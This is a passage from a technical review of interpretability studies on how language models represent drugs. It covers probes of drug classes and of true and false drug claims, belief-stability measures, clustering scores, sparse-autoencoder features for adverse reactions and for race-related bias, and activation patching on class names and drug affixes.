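| Predicted AUC | 0.556 | 0.733 |
| Llama's AUC | 0.556 | 0.733 |

The combined accuracies assume five folds, so the training result has four times the weight of the held-out one. The match shows that Llama's results could be obtained without any knowledge of pharmacology, though it does not prove that the tokenizer made exactly these splits. This calculation does not explain why OpenBioLLM's single-token scores are slightly higher and vary between folds.

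The cross-validation does not explain the weak scores. For single tokens, Khwaja and colleagues kept each group of examples entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They do not define the groups, but one group per question would be sensible and would fit Llama's results, since its AUC is identical in every fold. If the grouping had removed something the probe needed, accuracy would have been high in training and low on the test, but it was about equally low in both.

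Using later layers does not fix the single-token probe either. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations for "central", "nervous" and "system" cannot depend, at any layer, on whether "stimulants" or "depressants" comes next. A probe trained only on the last token of the name would be a fairer test of whether a single activation can encode the class.

The experiment therefore shows that different phrases produce different sums, but not whether these models represent the difference between activating a receptor and blocking it. The meaning of a class name is "distributed across tokens" in the sense that the name has several tokens, as any long phrase does.

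### Tests that would be more informative

A better experiment would probe the names of drugs instead of the names of classes. Researchers could train a probe on the activations at the last token of the names of some alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists, then test it on held-out drugs. To prevent the probe from relying on spelling, they would have to hold out all drugs that share an affix. If the training set contained prazosin and doxazosin, the test set should include phentolamine, an alpha-antagonist without the -azosin ending.

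Drugs with misleading names, such as naphazoline and antazoline, would make the test stricter. Only naphazoline is an alpha-agonist, so a probe that gave both drugs that label would probably be detecting their shared suffix. Researchers could also compare probe accuracy at each layer with accuracy on the embeddings. If accuracy on unseen drugs rose from near chance on the embeddings to 90% in the middle layers, the increase would have to come from the model's processing and not from the individual tokens.

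Paraphrases would provide a weaker test. A probe trained on "alpha-agonists" and "alpha-antagonists" could be tested on "drugs that stimulate alpha receptors" and "alpha blockers". Correct classifications would show that the model represents phrases with similar meanings in similar ways. But they might still reflect the general difference between "stimulate" and "block", which a model could learn without any information about particular drugs.

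### Probes for true and false drug claims

Researchers can also use probes to look for signs that a model treats a claim about a drug as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They used three sets of statements, one each about medicines, cities and the meanings of words.

The researchers took drugs and their indications from DrugBank, a database of medicines. They used two language-processing programs to find disease names in the first sentence of each indication, and kept only the names both programs found. They then put each drug and disease into a fixed sentence. For example, "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" counts as true, and "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina" counts as false. PR-104 is an experimental cancer drug, so "indicated"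 here doesn't always mean formally approved.

A third group of statements linked invented drugs to invented diseases, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". The researchers labelled these "neither", because a model could not have learned whether they were true. The full medical set had 2,961 true statements, 2,942 false ones and 1,000 about invented drugs.

About half of the statements contained the word "not", so a probe cannot succeed just by learning which drugs and diseases go together. It must also reverse its answer when the sentence denies the link. Each drug–disease pair appeared in only one of the training, calibration and test sets, but the same drug could appear in several sets with different diseases. The test therefore measures performance on new drug–disease pairs, not necessarily on new drugs.

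Many earlier truth probes read only the last token of a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, sAwMIL, considers every token, in three steps:

1. It trains a linear classifier on whole statements, on the assumption that at least one token in each positive example carries the signal.
2. It uses that classifier to score the individual tokens, and labels the highest-scoring ones as positive if they belong to the part that completes the claim, here the disease.
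3. It trains a second linear classifier on those tokens.

The researchers trained one such probe for "true", one for "false" and one for "neither", then combined the three scores into probabilities. They used the calibration set to decide how strong the evidence for a label had to be. If no label, or more than one, met that standard, the combined probe abstained.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. By this measure, sAwMIL averaged 0.79 on the medical test set when it had to classify every statement. When it could abstain, it averaged 0.87 on the statements it did classify. The table compares its scores with abstention to those of two alternatives. The mean-difference probe compares the average activations of true and false statements, and labels a statement "neither" when it cannot classify it as either true or false. The last column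 shows the scores from asking the model directly in a multiple-choice question.

| Model | sAwMIL | Mean-difference probe | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B, chat version | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-7B, chat version | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat version | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
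| Average of all 16 models | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The second and third models had extra medical training, but it made little difference to what a probe could read in this test. Their sAwMIL scores are almost the same as the general Llama model's.

Part of the gap between the first and last columns comes from the comparison itself, so the gap may overstate how much more models know about drugs than their answers show. The probe learned from 3,849 labelled statements, whereas the models answered without any examples. Small changes to the wording of the question could also change the scores considerably, and some models without chat training scored close to zero. Fine-tuning the models on the same statements and then asking them directly would be a fairer comparison.

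Probes trained on one subject also worked on others. A probe trained only on cities scored 0.62 on medicines, and one trained on word meanings scored 0.72. Neither probe's training data included drug claims, so neither could have relied on particular drug names. These scores are much stronger evidence of a general signal than a perfect score on two repeated phrases.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the signal affects what a model writes. They added the "true" direction to the activation just before the end of a statement, or subtracted it, and measured the change in the probability of the correct ending. At the higher of two strengths, this changed the probability of the correct ending differently from that of random tokens in 41 of 48 combinations of model and subject, compared with 24 for the mean-difference probe.

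These results suggest that models use something close to what the probe reads. But comparison with random tokens is a weak test of a claim about drugs, because a direction that made every disease name more likely would pass without distinguishing the right disease from the wrong one. Comparing the correct disease with a plausible but incorrect one would be more convincing.

### Unfamiliar drugs, or unfamiliar spellings?

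If a probe could detect when a model had no knowledge of a drug, a medical chatbot could use it to trigger a warning or a database search. In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's test, the three-way probe sAwMIL handled invented drugs much better than the mean-difference probe, which often labelled claims about them as true or false with high confidence. However, sAwMIL had an advantage because its training data included invented drugs. A truth probe trained only on true and false claims would be a poor safeguard against unfamiliar drugs.

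How the researchers chose names may have made invented drugs easier to recognise. A program generated 500 names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones. The researchers discarded any that a medical language tool classified as a chemical or that closely matched a real drug in a Google search, which left 243. They kept real drug names only if the same tool classified them as chemicals. They also removed real drugs and diseases whose names were missing from several large collections of text.

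As a result, the real names tended to look like drug names and to occur in ordinary text, and the most drug-like invented names had been filtered out. A "neither" probe could do well by detecting odd spellings, even if the activations carried no signal that the model lacked the relevant facts. Good performance across subjects does not rule this out, because the researchers also generated the invented cities and words from letter patterns.

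Invented names with a real affix, like dimicillin, would be a harder test. So would drugs that came on the market after a model's training ended. They have official names and real indications, but the model could not have learned about them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts from after the training date, and say that their invented statements need further validation.

### Adding invented drugs to the true statements

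*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses the same drug claims to study how easily a model's judgements change. The paper calls a statement a "belief" if a probe or the model's own answer classifies it as true. The term does not imply that models believe things as people do.

The researchers tested 21 models with up to 73 billion parameters. They added drugs from books, films and games, which may appear in the models' training data, and a second set of invented names that imitated the fictional ones. In the probing experiment, they retrained sAwMIL with one of these groups labelled "true", then checked which real, true claims changed category. As a control, they labelled random numbers "true", using numbers with the same general distribution as real activations.

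Across the 21 models, the original probes had accepted 12,679 true medical claims and failed to accept 1,622.

| Added to the "true" group | Accepted claims lost | Share lost | Claims gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names that imitate real drugs | 384 | 3.0% | 844 |
| Invented names that imitate fictional drugs | 396 | 3.1% | 377 |
| Fictional drugs | 237 | 1.9% | 604 |
| Random numbers | 389 | 3.1% | 222 |

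The probing results for medicines do not show that unfamiliar drug names have a special effect. Invented drugs caused more losses than fictional ones, which fits the researchers' view that unfamiliar material is more disruptive, but random numbers caused as many losses as invented drugs.

It is also unclear whether these losses describe the language model, because retraining a probe moves the probe's boundary but leaves the model and its activations unchanged. When Dies, Maynard and colleagues used a mean-difference probe instead, random numbers caused it to stop accepting 54% of the medical claims it had accepted. They attribute this to the probe's sensitivity, and the smaller changes in sAwMIL may also reflect the probe rather than the model.

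A second experiment tested the models' answers by placing 100 statements about invented or fictional things before a question about a real claim. When the added statements were about invented places, the typical model abandoned 51% to 53% of the true claims about cities it had previously accepted, compared with 27% when they were about fictional places. The difference was smaller for medicines.

One reason may be that fictional drug names, like invented ones, are largely unfamiliar to the model. The researchers estimated familiarity from the probability that a model assigned to the tokens in the names. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.38 for true drug claims, 0.06 for fictional drugs and 0.03 for invented ones. The gap between fictional and invented names was wider for cities, at 0.17 and 0.02.

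Dies and colleagues also looked for patterns in the real drug claims that changed category. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested themes, which the researchers combined by hand. In 12 models, the fragile claims included treatments that were nearly correct, such as morphine for colic. In nine, they included broad uses, such as doxycycline for "bacterial infections", and in seven they included experimental drugs such as XL999 and ABT-888, whose code names contain no affix. In four, they included claims about ponatinib and coronary artery disease, where a side effect could be mistaken for a use. These themes are exploratory, but they are a reason to check drug claims that depend on a qualification or on the difference between treating a condition and causing it.

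### How well drug claims hold up

In September 2026, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that does not require relabelling invented drugs as true. It asks how often a claim P still counts as true when the model reads it together with another statement x that the probe has not classified as false. The score is

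stability of P = number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t ÷ total number of statements x

The researchers estimate Pr(P given x) by applying a probe to a sentence of the form "Given x, P." The threshold t is the lowest probability among the claims that the probe originally classified as true. If the probability of a claim about pentobarbital and insomnia stayed above t given three of four other statements, the claim's stability would be 0.75.

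Across 12 chat models, the median of the average scores was 0.71 for medicines, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.88 for cities. Some small models, including Llama-3.2-3B, scored much lower on medicines than larger models in the same family, but size had no consistent effect across all subjects.

The lower stability score for medicines may partly reflect less accurate probes. In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's tests, sAwMIL scored 0.79 on medicines and 0.96 on cities when it had to classify every statement. A less accurate probe will put more claims on the wrong side of a threshold even if the model represents them consistently. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities also moved most stability scores closer to 1, so the 0.71 can be interpreted only within this method.

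To test whether stability predicted behaviour, the researchers paired claims that the probe had given similar probabilities but different stability scores. They asked each model whether a claim was true, then challenged its answer three times, as a user who disagreed might. After each challenge, they measured how much the probability of the model's first answer had changed in either direction.

For medicines, the less stable claims moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models, with a median difference of 2.6 percentage points per challenge. The same was true in 10 of 12 models for each of the other subjects, but the estimates were imprecise. Across the 36 combinations of model and subject, the 95% interval was entirely above zero in 11, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. This supports a weak link between stability and resistance to challenge, but it doesn't provide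 a reliable way to predict how a model will respond to a particular patient.

Resistance to challenge is not always desirable. Dies and colleagues point out that a wrong judgement can be highly stable if no evidence changes it. A model that kept attributing naphazoline's effects to antazoline, no matter how often a pharmacist corrected it, would score well on this measure.

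## Clusters and sparse features: how drugs are arranged inside models

Training a probe requires a label chosen in advance, such as "beta blocker". Researchers can also study how a model arranges drugs without training a probe, either by measuring whether similar drugs have similar activations or by splitting each activation into thousands of small features and looking at what activates each feature.

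### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how well labelled points fall into separate groups. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is

s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own group than to any other. A score of 0 means it is equally close to its own group and the nearest other group, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The overall score is the average over all points. By convention, a point alone in its group scores 0.

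Atenolol and timolol are beta blockers, while amlodipine is a calcium channel blocker. Doctors use atenolol and amlodipine for high blood pressure, but timolol mostly as eye drops for glaucoma. In a hypothetical model, the distance from atenolol to amlodipine is 2, from atenolol to timolol 4, and from amlodipine to timolol 5.

| Drug | By specialty: a and b | Score | By mechanism: a and b | Score |
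|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atenolol | 2 and 4 | 0.50 | 4 and 2 | −0.50 |
| Amlodipine | 2 and 5 | 0.60 | Alone in its group | 0 |
| Timolol | Alone in its group | 0 | 4 and 5 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.37 | | −0.10 |

Both cases use the same activations with different labels. This imaginary model arranges the drugs by specialty more than by mechanism. Timolol eye drops, like other beta blockers, can trigger asthma attacks, but a model that associated timolol mainly with eye medicines might leave out that warning.

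### Specialty or mechanism?

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) made this comparison in five open models. They gave each model sentences such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin" and recorded the activations at every layer. They then reduced each activation to 30 numbers with UMAP, a compression method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Finally, they calculated the silhouette score for both ways of grouping the drugs.

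| Model | Specialty, best layer | Mechanism, best layer | Specialty, average of layers | Mechanism, average of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.19 ± 0.13 | 0.07 ± 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.05 ± 0.12 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.01 ± 0.10 | −0.01 ± 0.08 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

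The paper's main claim is that drugs in Llama3.3-70B cluster better by medical specialty than by mechanism of action. The error ranges for the two clustering scores overlap (0.06 to 0.32 for specialty, −0.01 to 0.15 for mechanism). The difference could still be real, especially because both scores come from the same drugs. A better test would resample the drugs many times and count how often specialty scored higher.

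It is also unclear what the error ranges measure. Marinescu and colleagues say they estimated uncertainty by repeated resampling. But they label the ranges for the layer averages as standard deviations across layers, and for drugs they report identical ranges for the best layer and the last layer. If the ranges measure variation between layers, they don't show how much the scores would change with a different set of drugs.

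The paper also extends the claim to "most models", which the results hardly support. At the best layer, specialty scores only 0.02 or 0.03 higher than mechanism in Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen, and the two are equal in GPT-OSS. When scores are averaged over all layers, mechanism is slightly higher in all four models. Choosing the best layer separately for each grouping also inflates the scores, because the highest of 80 noisy values is usually an overestimate.

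The comparison may also favour specialty for a reason unrelated to the models. Grouping by mechanism usually produces more groups, so the nearest other group is likely to be closer, which lowers b and therefore the score. This effect is hard to estimate because the paper's text does not give the number of drugs. Shuffling the labels while keeping the group sizes the same would show what score each grouping gets by chance.

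The results therefore show only that, in one model, this set of drugs separated somewhat better by specialty than by mechanism, and neither grouping was tidy. Marinescu and colleagues kept the claim about Llama in the abstract when the paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026.

A model with a low silhouette score may still encode information about drugs' mechanisms. The score depends on overall distance, but a mechanism might affect only a few of the thousands of directions in an activation. A linear probe could find those directions even if the drugs did not form visible clusters. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, scored no higher than Gemma, but for the same reason this is weak evidence about which model encodes more information about drugs.

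### Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. It works in two steps:

z = σ(xW + b)

x̂ = zV + c

Here x is the activation and z has one number for each feature. The function σ sets weak values to zero, so most features are inactive. Each row of V is the direction of one feature. The second step multiplies the directions of the active features by their strengths and adds them up to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

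loss = squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × number of active features

A larger λ makes the network use fewer features. In a hypothetical example, the network represents ibuprofen as 3 times a "painkiller" direction plus 1 times a "medicine name" direction, with a small error left over.

Features come out of training without names, so researchers usually show a language model the texts in which a feature is most active and ask for a description. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, describes one in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, as "information related to pharmaceutical drugs and treatments". The feature makes words such as "overdose", "medications" and "therapies" more likely to come next. It could help to distinguish text about medicines from text about unrelated subjects, but it is too general to help distinguish an opioid from an antibiotic.

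A sparse autoencoder can approximate a model's activations well without finding the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

An inactive feature can be misleading too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses "absorption", in which a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, an "ibuprofen" feature might also encode that the drug is an anti-inflammatory. The general anti-inflammatory feature could then stay inactive for ibuprofen, even though the model represents the drug's class.

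### Predicting adverse reactions from drug names

In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) used sparse features to study what Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, represents about drug harms. They took 399 drug–reaction pairs from a standard reference set, 165 with good evidence that the drug caused the reaction and 234 with none.

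The researchers ran the model on each drug name and used a ready-made sparse autoencoder to convert activations of 3,584 numbers into 131,072 features. If a name had several tokens, they kept the highest value of each feature across those tokens. They then trained a logistic classifier for each reaction, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and tested each classifier with five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times.

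They also asked the model directly whether each drug was known to cause the reaction, and calculated an AUC from the probability of its "Yes" or "No" answer. The last column below gives the p-value for the difference between the two, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods performed equally well.

| Reaction | AUC of the sparse-feature classifier | p-value for the difference from asking directly |
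|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.957 | 0.001 |
| Acute liver injury | 0.902 | 0.789 |
| Heart attack | 0.954 | Below 0.001 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 0.963 | Below 0.001 |

The classifier did significantly better than the direct question for three reactions, but there was no clear difference for liver injury. Only the classifier learned from labelled examples, which gave it the same advantage that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes had. Berkowitz and colleagues also acknowledge that they did little to optimise the question.

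The researchers also trained small neural networks on the original activations and found no significant difference in performance from the sparse features. They conclude that converting activations to sparse features loses little information. The sparse features did not improve the predictions either, so their main advantage would have to be that people can understand them.

### Few drugs and many features

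The 399 pairs cover four reactions, so each classifier had about 100 pairs on average, with about 80 available for training. With 131,072 features, some will match the labels by chance. Suppose 40% of the drugs cause a reaction and 1,000 unrelated features are each active for four random drugs. About 26 of those features (0.4⁴ × 1,000) would be active only for drugs that cause the reaction.

Cross-validation protects the AUC from this problem. Berkowitz and colleagues also repeated the analysis with shuffled labels, and the AUCs were significantly lower than with the real ones. These checks are good evidence that the activations contain useful information, but not that each selected feature is meaningful, since a classifier can combine real signals with accidental ones.

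The selected features are hard to interpret. The researchers judged only 46.6% of them to be at least somewhat related to science. The kidney injury classifier, for example, used a feature described as "references to footwear or ankle attributes". The researchers speculate that this feature reflects conditions that affect mobility or circulation, but a chance match is at least as plausible.

Some of the odd descriptions may be wrong for medical text. Berkowitz and colleagues took their descriptions from Neuronpedia, which bases them on general writing. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that a feature Neuronpedia described as vehicle maintenance and repairs was often active on heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Another, described as highway development, was active on blood vessel procedures, apparently because of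 the word "bypass". The figure of 46.6% may therefore be too low, but confirming this would require checking the features on medical text.

### Reaction or drug class?

High AUCs could also come from recognising a drug's class rather than its particular reactions. According to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, the reference set covers 181 drugs from groups such as antibiotics, antidepressants and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs. The anti-inflammatories are well known to cause gastrointestinal bleeding, so a classifier that had learned only to recognise them could predict bleeding well.

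Suppose that 80% of the drugs in a test that cause bleeding are anti-inflammatories, and that none of the drugs that don't cause bleeding are. A classifier that scores every anti-inflammatory 1 and every other drug 0 would rank a drug that causes bleeding above one that doesn't in 80% of comparisons and tie in the other 20%. Ties count as half, so its AUC would be 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90, even though it could not distinguish one anti-inflammatory from another.

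Cross-validation does not rule this out. A test drug is new to the classifier, but drugs from the same class can be in the training set. If the classifier was trained on ibuprofen and ketoprofen, it may recognise flurbiprofen from its class or even from the shared affix -profen. A feature that responds only to "profen" would be enough, because the method keeps each feature's highest value across a name's tokens.

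Many drug reactions are class effects, so it can be reasonable for a classifier to use class information. But a classifier that relied on class would be least useful for drugs that differ from others in their class. For example, it might give the diabetes drugs troglitazone and rosiglitazone the same risk of liver failure. Such errors could limit the uses Berkowitz and colleagues suggest for these classifiers, which are expanding the reference sets that drug-safety researchers work with and possibly discovering unknown reactions.

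Holding out whole classes would be a stricter test. Researchers could also compare the classifier with one that sees only each drug's ATC group, or measure how well it ranks drugs within a single class. The reference set also matters. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* describes another drug-safety set, in which a drug counts as a negative example only if no drug in its class lists the reaction on its label. This rule makes the negative examples more trustworthy, but it removes the cases needed to test whether a classifier can tell related drugs apart.

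### Features that combine drug use and race

A sparse feature can also connect drugs with groups of patients. Ahsan and Wallace searched two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, for features that predicted whether a hospital discharge summary was about a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the predictions had to rely largely on other clues.

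In both models, the most predictive feature responded to terms such as "African-American" and to mentions of cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds. The researchers found a similar feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where a note about "cocaine and marijuana" was among the text that activated it most strongly. These examples involve illegal drug use, so they don't show that the feature also responds to prescription opioids or other medicines.

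Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature affects answers by increasing its strength while the model processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. The share of patients classified as likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

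The researchers describe this as a change in race alone, but the feature is also active on text about cocaine and imprisonment. Increasing it may have added those associations directly, regardless of the race the model assigned to the patient. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect because the researchers had to use features from later layers. The experiment shows that this mixture of concepts can change an answer, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from race.

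In a simple task, the smaller model was asked to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, and it described a Black patient 88% of the time. Telling it to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero lowered it to 46%.

The method worked much less well on realistic notes. Ahsan and Wallace added either "African-American" or "white" to notes that mentioned cocaine, then asked whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse. The smaller model leaned slightly more towards "Yes" for Black patients. Setting seven race-related features to zero changed the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" by only 0.8%. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race had more effect but overcorrected, and the model then leaned towards "Yes" for white patients.

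In another test, the models decided whether to prescribe pain medicines such as oxycodone, an opioid, in 100 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's race and name. Every patient should have received treatment. The smaller model leaned towards prescribing for Black patients and the larger one for white patients. Removing the race-related features changed the scores by 0.3% at most. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race may be spread over many features and mixed with clinical information. A hospital could therefore use such a feature as a warning sign, but could not assume that switching it off would make prescribing fair.

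### Do sparse features beat plain probes?

Researchers disagree about whether sparse features are worth the effort when a plain linear probe on the original activations can predict the same label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, mostly on Gemma-2-9B, with 113 classification tasks on subjects from grammar to news headlines. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples. With plenty of training data, adding sparse-feature probes to the methods they could choose from made the average result slightly worse.

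The researchers expected sparse features to help more when examples were scarce, because a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. They tested training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, as well as uneven classes and incorrect labels, and found no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. This weakens the argument that sparse features suit small medical datasets like the one Berkowitz and colleagues used.

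Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak comparison can make sparse features look better. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, sparse features won on 2.2% of the tasks. Taking the highest value of each feature over all tokens, as Berkowitz and colleagues did, raised this to 19.6%, but only the sparse probe then had access to every token. When they added a plain probe that could also combine information from all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

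Features can also be narrower than their descriptions. One feature for mentions of living rooms identified the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts, but 0.64 when the texts were translated into French. A drug feature could similarly respond to "acetaminophen" but not to "Tylenol", so it is worth testing on both brand and generic names.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for harmful requests. Plain probes detected them almost perfectly, even when the requests were disguised in new ways. Probes that used about 20 sparse features worked on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on new ones. As a result, the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, although it still found them useful for spotting misleading patterns in datasets.

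Newer designs have narrowed the gap without clearly reversing it. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports only marginal gains over earlier autoencoders on the 113 tasks. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), sparse autoencoders and plain probes both scored 92.21, while a slower method that works out the best sparse features separately for each activation scored 92.38. The improvement is very small, but it suggests that part of the problem lies in how autoencoders find features rather than in sparse features themselves.

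A probe may be able to detect a harmful reaction even when there are few examples of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam with one to ten positive examples. Adding 1,750 negative examples raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 over balanced training sets. A sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features did worse than one with about 16,000. Spam is easier to detect than a rare drug reaction, but these results suggest adding many drugs without the reaction to the training set before trying a larger set of features.

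The strongest recent defence of sparse features concerns steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to topics using posts that people had already tagged, instead of automatic descriptions. These features steered the model much better than earlier research had suggested, although asking the model to write about the topic still worked better. Some earlier failures may therefore have been caused by poor labels, which are also a concern with the footwear feature in the kidney classifier.

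Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in tasks and comparisons. For a known label such as "opioid", a plain probe is the obvious starting point because it takes less compute and is usually at least as accurate. Sparse features are more useful for exploring what a model associates with a concept. For example, Ahsan and Wallace found cocaine among the terms that activated a race feature.

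## Activation patching and steering: which drug information the model uses

Researchers can use probes and sparse features to read information from a model's activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, they change the activations by patching or steering and check whether its answer changes.

### How patching works

A patching experiment has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model answers a question, and the researchers save its activations.
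2. In the corrupted run, the model answers a version of the question with one part changed, so that a different answer is correct.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted question again, but the researchers replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the patched run moves towards the clean answer, the copied activation carries information that affects the answer. To measure this, researchers take the score that the model gives to the clean answer and subtract the score for the alternative. This number is the logit difference, LD. The normalised patching effect is

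effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) ÷ (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.8 in the patched run. The effect is (1.8 + 2) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.76, so the copied activation closed 76% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

A high effect shows that an activation is enough to restore the answer, not that the model needs it. The model may carry the same information at several tokens, in which case it could lose one copy without changing its answer. To test whether the model needs the activation, researchers have to patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one.

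### Swapping the class name

Khwaja and colleagues patched Llama-3.1-8B and OpenBioLLM-8B on two-choice questions like those in their accuracy test. In their example, the clean question asks whether ergotamine or araldite belongs to the "vasoconstrictor agents", and the answer is ergotamine. The corrupted question asks about "bronchoconstrictor agents", which narrow the airways, and the answer becomes araldite. The models' preferences mostly reversed when the question changed, so the patches had a difference to restore.

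Khwaja and colleagues first copied the residual stream at one token and one layer at a time. Patching the class-name tokens affected the answer in the first ten of the 32 layers, most strongly at tokens in the middle of the name rather than the last one. They then patched the outputs of the MLP blocks. Changing a single block did very little, so they replaced the outputs of about ten neighbouring layers at once. The average maximum effect was 0.76 for the class-name tokens, compared with 0.80 for the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They conclude that early layers are key to storing knowledge of drug classes.

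The experiment doesn't show that the patched activations store drug knowledge, because the two questions differ only in the class name. At the start of the first layer, a token's activation is just its embedding, so copying the embedding of "vaso" over that of "broncho" has the same result as retyping the question. If the two class names differ in only one token, this patch must have an effect of exactly 1, whatever the model has learned about drugs.

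By the later layers, attention has already copied the difference to other tokens, so correcting it at the original token comes too late. The ten-layer limit probably reflects when the model finishes processing the class name more than where it stores facts about the class.

The wording may also explain why the middle tokens had the strongest effect. "Vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" start differently but end in the same way. The last token, "agents", differs between the two runs only because of what attention has brought to it from earlier tokens. Kevin Meng and colleagues had found the strongest effects at the last token of a fact's subject. Khwaja and colleagues contrast their result with this finding and speculate that models process drug classes through different circuits. But Meng's group corrupted its prompts by adding random noise to every token of the subject,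 so the difference between its runs was not mainly at the beginning of the subject. Questions about "agents that constrict blood vessels" and "agents that constrict airways" would help to decide between these explanations. If the strongest effect moved to the end of the phrase, its position would depend on where the wordings differ.

The MLP result is more informative because those patches leave the original embedding in place. An effect of 0.76 means that the early MLP blocks' output can largely outweigh the wrong word's embedding, so these blocks do process the class name. The comparison with 0.80 adds little, because every difference between the two runs begins at the class name and has to reach the final token to affect the answer. High values at both positions are therefore likely for almost any pair of questions.

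These experiments also did not change the drug, so they cannot show how a model connects ergotamine to its class. Khwaja and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study individual drugs.

### Swapping the affix

Mo and colleagues changed the drug name between prompts. The clean prompt contained an invented name with a real affix, such as dimicillin, and the corrupted prompt contained a fully invented name, such as dimiglimto. In another version, the clean name had a real stem and an invented affix.

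Patching requires the clean and corrupted prompts to line up token by token, so the researchers kept only sets of names with equal numbers of tokens. They also required the probability of the target answer to be more than 0.1 higher with the real drug name than with the fully invented name. This left 168 cases, covering 56 of the 653 affixes in the full study. The results therefore show how affix information travels through a model that responds to it, but not how often models respond.

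In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, restoring the affix had strong effects at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the final token of the prompt in later layers. Restoring the stem had much weaker effects. The researchers repeated the multiple-choice test on Meditron3, the medical version of Qwen, measuring the change in the probability of the correct definition instead of the normalised effect.

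| Where they copied the activation | Layer with the largest effect (0 to 27) | Rise in probability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the drug name | 1 | 0.4 |
| Middle tokens of the drug name | 0 | 2.3 |
| Second-to-last token of the drug name | 3 | 8.6 |
| Last token of the drug name | 4 | 17.6 |
| Tokens of the correct definition | 19 | 1.9 |
| Final token of the prompt | 25 | 27.3 |

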